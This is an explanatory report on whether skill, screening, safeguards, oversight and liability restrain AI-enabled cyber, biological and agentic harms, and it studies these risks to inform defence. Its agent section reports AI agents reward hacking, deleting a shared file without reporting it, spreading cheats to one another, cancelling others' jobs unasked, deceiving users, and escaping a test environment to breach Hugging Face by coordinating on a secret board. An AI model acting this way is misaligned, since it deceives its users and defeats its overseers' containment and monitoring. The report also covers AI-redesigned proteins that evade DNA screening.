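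The attack on lattice cryptography that Anthropic reported does not break the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack gains its advantage as each structured component gets larger, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the components the same size and add more of them. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography, and NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said it remains confident in its standards.

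The review group expects the attack to improve. It recommends hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both, and systems that let operators replace one method without rebuilding everything else. Following this advice would make the next replacement much more like an ordinary software update.

Two days later, American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them about a more urgent problem, weaknesses in cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses.

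Neither the companies nor the government has said which methods are weak. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for several methods, including all but the larger versions of elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web. But it accepted RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from this guidance that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed.

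That inference may be wrong. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually recommends only one method from each broad family, so a method left off its list isn't necessarily insecure. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA did not call any of the listed methods broken or weakened, and had not approved any of them for national security systems anyway.

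Secrecy hinders defenders as well as attackers, because operators who don't know which method is weak can't replace it first. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that people panic without solid information, and that upgrading computer systems in a panic is expensive. It calls for the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak. Publishing the details would help operators set priorities, but it could also give attackers a usable attack years before everyone had replaced the weak method. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop such attacks. They acknowledge that other laboratories are advancing too, so secrecy can only delay attackers.

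Some defenders need much more time than others. A well-staffed company may need only months to move its systems to post-quantum cryptography, a change that the US government expects to take up to nine years across federal agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they previously intended. A June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything.

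Valsorda explains that signatures are harder to replace than key agreement. Two computers that both support a new way of agreeing on keys can start using it immediately. But a system that adds a new signature method stays vulnerable until it stops accepting the old one, because an attacker can still forge old signatures.

Some damage can't be repaired. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Switching to new cryptography protects future messages, but not the copies adversaries have already stored.

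Disclosure has gone fairly well so far, since the companies reported the weaknesses promptly and tested replacements already existed. This was partly luck, because cryptographers had spent years preparing the replacements in response to quantum computers, not AI. If a similar discovery affected a method with no replacement, even the best-prepared organisations would have nothing to install.

### Organisations that fall behind

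Many organisations won't keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new technology and defences. It points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable long-run result assumes that companies will invest in defence. Attackers gain if they invest and defenders don't.

Their formula shows how quickly the security gap between organisations could widen. Suppose that AI raises the number of vulnerabilities an attacker finds from 10 to 50 out of 100. A defender that used to find 10 and now finds 90, and repairs them all, would face five zero days instead of nine, while a defender that does nothing would face 50 usable vulnerabilities instead of 10. A hospital that never installs updates is as exposed as the defender that does nothing, even if its suppliers find and fix every flaw.

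Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are among the systems at real risk. They consider programmes such as Glasswing important but insufficient, and want public investment in AI-assisted *red-teaming*, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. A school would then know what to repair, but would still need someone to do the work. Automatic updates would help more, but organisations whose equipment can't accept them may have to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

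Patching software or proving it correct doesn't stop criminals from tricking employees into revealing their passwords. These attacks don't need a software vulnerability, and AI makes it easier to write convincing emails.

There is clearer evidence that AI can help attackers than that it has increased the harm they do. CyberGym and ExploitGym measure what AI agents can do in tests, and attacks involving agents show that some people use them in practice. Neither the tests nor the attacks show how much AI has increased total damage. A rise in reported attacks wouldn't show this either, since a break-in that used AI can look just like one that didn't.

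The evidence that defensive AI offsets cheaper attacks on well-maintained systems is *partial*. AI has found flaws that developers then repaired, and it has proved that some programs are free of certain errors. Researchers have measured these effects in only a small part of the world's software, and they have counted flaws rather than measured harm. The grade would rise to *strong* if losses at organisations that update quickly stayed level or fell while attackers' tools kept improving.

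The evidence that AI helps defenders as much as attackers is *weak* for poorly maintained systems. AI could protect these systems if suppliers used it to find flaws and installed the repairs automatically, but the public results from bug-finding programmes don't show that suppliers are doing this. The grade would fall to *contradicted* if organisations with poorly maintained systems kept suffering more break-ins through flaws that suppliers had already fixed.

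## Do practical skill, screening and safeguards limit biological misuse?

Protecting people from a new disease takes far longer than patching software, so defence against biological weapons depends more on preventing attacks. AI could make prevention harder, because it gives many more people cheap access to expert biological knowledge.

Three forces oppose this driver. Laboratory work takes practical skill that people can't easily learn from text. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous orders and refuse them. AI developers can add safeguards that stop their models from helping with biological misuse. Safeguards are a brake because they slow the spread of knowledge, while skill and screening are offsets because they limit misuse without slowing that spread.

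### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were outperforming biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). Someone whose experiment had failed could now ask a chatbot why, when they might once have needed a colleague with years of training.

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether such advice helps people do the work. Earlier hands-on trials had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks of summer 2025 on five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing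 a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

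The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecast implied about 21 finishers in the AI group, but only four people finished, compared with five in the other group.

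So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large benefit from AI. If three more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead by seven to five. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

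Other results suggest that AI helped a little. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

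The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder in those respects. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, which might make it easier.

The age of the models is a bigger reason for caution. The newest ones in the trial came out in August 2025, and participants could use them for about two weeks at most. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

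### Why high test scores didn't help more

In a written test, experts put precise questions to the model, but a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA task, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Participants may also have underused the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine. But heavier AI users did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the group without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

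Trained biologists can spot an AI's wrong answers more easily than novices can, so a trial of novices probably understates how much AI helps experts. Such a trial also can't measure whether AI leads more people to attempt misuse. If twice as many people tried, twice as many would succeed, even if AI didn't improve each person's chances.

Even a much larger effect on novices might not raise the danger proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

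AI has also kept improving. In November 2026, OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins, a job that usually takes specialised biology models. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. If each design independently had that chance, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that bound. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, and binding a target is only an early step towards a useful medicine. But the trial's participants struggled most where they needed correct sequences, which is the kind of work that newer models do better.

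### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical DNA, which laboratories often order online. Major suppliers commonly compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but smaller ones do so inconsistently (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

Because screening software looks for similarity, an AI tool might defeat it by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks different but it still works. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). Thousands of AI-redesigned variants got past the software, and the researchers then worked with its makers to fix it. In a second test, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences,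 GlobalSpec reports. The variants were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), a follow-up by one of the study's co-authors, tested four of the updated tools on shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. Two tools reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. One outside scientist told the Science Media Centre that predicting which newly invented proteins could be dangerous will be a significant challenge. Checking for similarity to known threats is little help with such proteins.

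A miss rate of 3% is less worrying if suppliers report what they catch. If every dangerous order had the same 3% chance of getting through, a buyer would on average have about 32 orders flagged before one succeeded. Reporting those orders would give the authorities many chances to step in, but it doesn't help if the buyer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) therefore set goals for coverage as well as accuracy. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Up to one supplier in five might still not screen. They also want policies and public disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers those are.

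### Who has to screen

| Place | Position in December 2026 | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024; ministers considering a law | Nobody |

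*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the American policy. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software verified by the standards agency NIST, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The 2024 rules relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

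The policy's biggest gap is research without federal funding, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates at 25% of American work on human pathogens. A supplier that serves both federally funded and other customers may screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it to.

Biosecurity experts see other weaknesses too. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomes the move to verified screening but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules apply only to new benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Manufacturers can offer to buy back old machines but don't have to. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks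 as well.

Congress could close the funding gap. A bipartisan Senate bill from January 2026 would require screening in the private sector, and the House has a similar bill. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter in favour of such a law. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, whose own industry the law would regulate.

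The European Union's proposal covers the whole market and would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. In August, British ministers were considering whether to amend existing laws to require screening, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). China has no national screening policy, though large suppliers such as BGI say they screen.

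American rules also influence foreign suppliers, who want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins think regulating the American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders. The current policy covers fewer orders because it leaves out privately funded buyers.

### Safeguards and open-weight models

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers that watch a conversation and block harmful answers. These measures don't always work. According to The Star, The New York Times reported in April 2026 that chatbots had told scientists how to make and use biological weapons, and that some had suggested ways to avoid detection. The chatbots were unnamed, so it's unclear whether the strongest safeguards failed or weaker ones did. The scientists also had the knowledge to ask good questions and understand the answers, which Active Site's novices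 often lacked.

The Active Site trial can't show how well safeguards work, because its models ran without classifiers. A trial comparing novices using the same model with and without classifiers would be more informative. Outside testing is also uneven. A June 2026 US order asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models, and Anthropic's Amodei called that month for mandatory third-party testing.

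Open-weight models are the main way around safeguards. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so safeguards on the leading models mostly delay misuse. If that gap holds, people will be able to download models as capable as the best of December 2026 before the American screening policy takes full effect.

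A developer can make misuse harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because retraining a model to stop refusing doesn't teach it what it never learned. A user with the right data could still add the missing knowledge. This takes some expertise, but Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) relays a warning that coding agents may soon make it easy.

Specialised biology models have even fewer protections. Shaping Tomorrow reports that only 3.2% (about 38) of the 1,196 models Epoch AI had catalogued by February 2026 had any documented safeguards. Many of the others probably do harmless work, so the figure overstates the danger. But about one in five models in the catalogue is a retrained version of an earlier one, so a missing safeguard can carry over into many later models.

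NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's early demonstration of a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins that does not stop them from working. The mark could support screening by helping DNA suppliers recognise where a design came from. However, a criminal could use a design tool that doesn't add the mark.

### Why the lack of attacks proves little

Nobody has publicly identified a biological attack that AI made possible. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but biological attacks are so rare that a few years without one are likely even if the risk has risen. If one happened every 20 years on average, the chance of none in two years would be about 90%. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be 82%, so two years without an attack would barely help distinguish the two cases.

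An attack would also lag behind the AI that helped with it, because attackers need time to gain skills and materials. Police may stop a plot without discovering or announcing that AI played a part.

The evidence that practical skill limits misuse is *partial*. Almost all the novices in the Active Site trial failed to complete the core tasks, even with AI and no classifiers to block its answers. But the uncertainty interval is wide and the models are old. The grade would rise to *strong* if a larger trial with current models gave the same result, and fall to *contradicted* if most novices in that trial completed the tasks.

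The evidence that screening limits misuse is also *partial*. Updated software catches most AI-redesigned sequences in tests, but some suppliers don't use such software, and none of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom yet requires every supplier to screen. The grade would rise if undercover test orders showed that nearly all suppliers refused dangerous requests.

The evidence that safeguards in models limit biological misuse is *weak*. Chatbots have given dangerous answers despite them, users can remove them from open-weight models, and no laboratory trial has measured how much they reduce what a novice can do. A trial in which safeguards made a clear difference would raise the grade to *partial*, but only for models that people can't download.

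## Do unreliability, oversight and liability restrain autonomous agents?

An AI agent can do harm its user doesn't intend. It may delete the wrong files, buy the wrong thing or cheat to finish a task. The less closely people supervise it, the more likely it is to do damage before anyone notices.

People may refuse to trust unreliable agents with important work, and companies may fear lawsuits or losses that their insurance won't cover. Both would slow the handover of work to agents, while better training and closer monitoring could reduce the risk from the work agents are given. By late 2026, agents from some developers behaved much better in tests than agents from others, but people were supervising agents less closely as they got used to them.

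### Agents with access to people's accounts

In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. A Dot can send emails and make purchases on its own initiative if the user connects the relevant accounts. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that both Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can reach a user's emails, logins and calendar.

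CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that, according to Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. Opening an account doesn't show how much someone lets an agent do, but it removes one obstacle to letting the agent do more.

Cost restricted access to Dots only briefly. They use so much computing power that OpenAI at first offered them to individuals only on its $100-a-month plan. By December it had found cheaper models to run them on, including one that costs about a seventh as much on harder everyday tasks, and it opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

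Agents already cause some damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. About 17% describe destructive actions. An AI classifier rated 79% of the complaints as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks went well.

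### How errors accumulate

Agents often have the skills for each step of a long task but fail to string the steps together, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed. A simple model shows why length matters so much. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, measured by how long the work takes a skilled person. If H is the agent's time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

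chance of success = 0.5^(t/H)

The best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues. Under this model of failure, that means a 2.5% chance of failing per hour, so an agent that worked eight hours a day would fail on almost one day in five.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest task an agent can do at any required success rate:

t = H × log₂(1 / success rate)

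Real agents' horizons shrink more at high success rates than a constant failure rate would predict. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it estimated horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. The difference is probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so agents fail some short tasks that are hard for them.

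The values in the last column of the table come from a logistic curve, the kind METR uses, fitted through GPT-5's two results and scaled up to a 27-hour horizon. This assumes that today's models have the same pattern of failures as GPT-5.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
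| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The bottom row is only a rough guide. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But even the better figure suggests that an agent that must succeed 99% of the time can work alone only on fairly small jobs.

Agents look weaker still on work outside METR's tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the two companies. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long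 as Google's. Some of that gap may be error from converting benchmark scores into time horizons. Still, both results suggest that the table overstates how well agents do ordinary office work.

Unreliability restrains agents less each time their horizon doubles. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. If the 99% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 23 minutes to a full working day in about 16 months, or from six minutes to a full working day in about 23 months. Naam's data suggest it would take longer, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

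Users can also reduce the effect of unreliability by checking the work in stages. Suppose someone splits a 27-hour project into nine three-hour parts and checks each one before the agent goes on. With a constant failure rate, each part has a 93% chance of being right the first time, and the agent would have to redo fewer than one part on average. Without the checks, the whole project would have a 50% chance of success. Checking in stages works well for software, where a program can often do the checking, but badly for emails, which can't be taken back once the agent has sent them.

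So far, people seem to consider risk when deciding what work to give agents. According to a summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026 found that most agent actions through its public API, which connects other companies' software to its models, were low-risk and reversible. Software engineering made up nearly half of the activity. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are slow to hand over consequential work. But the study predates Dots and Muse, which put agents in charge of purchases and private messages.

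### Can developers train agents not to cheat?

An agent that can do the work may still cheat through *reward hacking*, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies whoever or whatever scores the task without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and then finished without reporting this.

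That scenario comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and repeated each version five times. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the figures for Anthropic's models and for Grok.

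| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and include some of the most capable models. This suggests that how much a model cheats depends a great deal on how its developer trains it, and that cheating is not an unavoidable result of training capable agents.

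AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reached a similar conclusion in July from its own tests of hacking ability. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives results for five models, all of which cheated, at rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, as well as on capability. It treats its rates as minimums because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

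OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in July and less in December. OpenAI may have made progress, but the two sets of tests are too different to show it. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't easily train models on them, but a model may still recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Comparing developers can't isolate the effect of effort, because their models differ in many other ways. An experiment on instructions gives more direct evidence. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, first with no rule against cheating and then with progressively stricter ones. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings led four models to cheat more. Telling an agent not to cheat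 therefore helps a lot on average, but an operator can't rely on it.

Even a low rate of cheating can cause a lot of harm if agents do enough tasks. At a rate of 0.8%, agents doing a million tasks a day would cheat on 8,000 of them, the same number as at 8% with 100,000 tasks a day. A tenfold increase in use would therefore cancel out a tenfold drop in the cheating rate. AISI also warns that more capable models could do more damage each time they cheat, even if the rate stays the same, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

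### Agents in teams

Good behaviour in a single agent doesn't always carry over to a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software tasks to one agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All agents in a team used the same Claude model.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. On another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the Mythos Preview team scored only 3 points worse than the single agent, while the other models' teams scored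 12 to 17 points worse. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or from how the team did on a different job.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from *diffusion of responsibility*, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each assume that somebody else will help. Agents given only part of the job were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed that it missed sick patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to another agent. Across the five models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. They explained much less of the gap on the news task.

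Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing up the tasks and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

Personal agents form a different kind of team, in which each works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking or a queue for software updates. In all four settings, the group did worse when everyone had their own agent than when one agent served them all. With the shared computing budget, personal agents using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64%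 for a single agent. Agents using some other models cancelled or cut back one another's jobs without asking several times per trial.

The remedies depended on the setting. A team lead helped with the computing budget. At the clinic, the agents often offered urgent patients an alternative to a same-day appointment, such as a place on a waiting list. Clearer booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The clinic could write those instructions because it ran the calendar. When one person's Dot negotiates with another person's Muse, there may be nobody who can set the rules for both.

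Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those next to a cheating agent cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Catching a cheat therefore isn't enough to stop it spreading if other agents can still see it. Operators would also have to remove the rejected work from the shared record, an easy fix that needs testing.

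### How closely people supervise

The simplest form of oversight is for a person to approve every action, but people do this less as they gain experience. Anthropic's February study of Claude Code, its programming agent, found that new users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, because they had moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

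This may be sensible, because constant requests wear people out. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 500 is for something that would do serious harm. The user would see a harmful request about once every ten days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones, and would probably no longer be reading them carefully. Similarly, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* notes Anthropic's argument that laws requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But its alternative, that people should be able to monitor agents effectively and intervene, is a harder standard to meet than asking for approval.

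Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong or deliberately breaks a rule. In AISI's tests, models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked.

People can also use software to monitor agents' actions and logs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled before the summer of 2026, includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. In five of these cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent on the list effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if somebody had applied it. But an agent that did erase the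 evidence would be less likely to appear on such a list. Researchers also expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents acted on their own, and OpenAI itself reported the breach.

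Several of the forces in this section failed together. The agents had learned to pursue a high score by means their developer didn't intend. Thousands of them worked together and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The test environment was supposed to contain misbehaving agents but didn't. Whatever monitoring OpenAI had in place failed to stop them before they reached another company's systems.

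Unreliability gave little protection either. If a thousand agents each have a 1% chance of finding a way out and try independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Agents that share what they learn should do even better. An error rate that makes one agent useless for office work may therefore not stop a large group that needs to succeed only once.

The breach led to more outside scrutiny. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating. METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent investigators examine the most serious ones, including what motivated the agents. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. That is a good reason to work on the agents' behaviour too, since a developer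 that relies only on containment has to block every possible escape route.

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes?

If companies have to pay for the harm their agents cause, they have a reason to supervise them. The best-known ruling so far, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a simple chatbot on the airline's website. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800.

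The principle would apply naturally to an agent that sends emails or signs up for services on a company's behalf. But the decision came from a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was too small to change how an airline operates. The case also offers little guidance on personal agents, where the user, the developer and the shop could all blame one another for a bad purchase.

Insurers could restrain agents faster than courts. Since January 2026, the insurance-data company Verisk has offered American insurers standard wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business whose policy has this exclusion must bear the loss itself or buy separate cover, and an insurer selling that cover can demand safeguards first. But a small business might overlook the exclusion, use agents without cover, and then be unable to compensate the people it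 harms.

Websites can refuse to deal with agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its browser agent shopped through customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself as AI. Perplexity answered that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. If shops win such disputes, they could block personal agents or require them to meet safety conditions. But Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools, so its decisions about which agents to admit may have little to do with safety.

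There is less evidence that customers are cancelling agents because of the risk. In 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would abandon more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of high costs, unclear benefits or poor risk controls. This is a forecast, and cancellations due to cost would not show that liability restrains agents.

The evidence that unreliability restrains agents is *partial*. In tests, agents succeed reliably only on short tasks, and in early 2026 people gave them mostly low-risk work. But this restraint is weakening as agents become able to complete longer tasks, and it offers little protection against large groups of agents. The grade would fall to *contradicted* if people gave agents consequential work on a large scale while agents still often failed at it.

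The evidence for better behaviour is also *partial*. Some developers' agents rarely cheat in tests, and clear responsibilities can make teams of agents safer. But other developers' agents cheat in more than half of runs, and nobody has shown that the best test results hold in everyday use. The grade would rise to *strong* if serious incidents became rarer while the use of agents kept growing.

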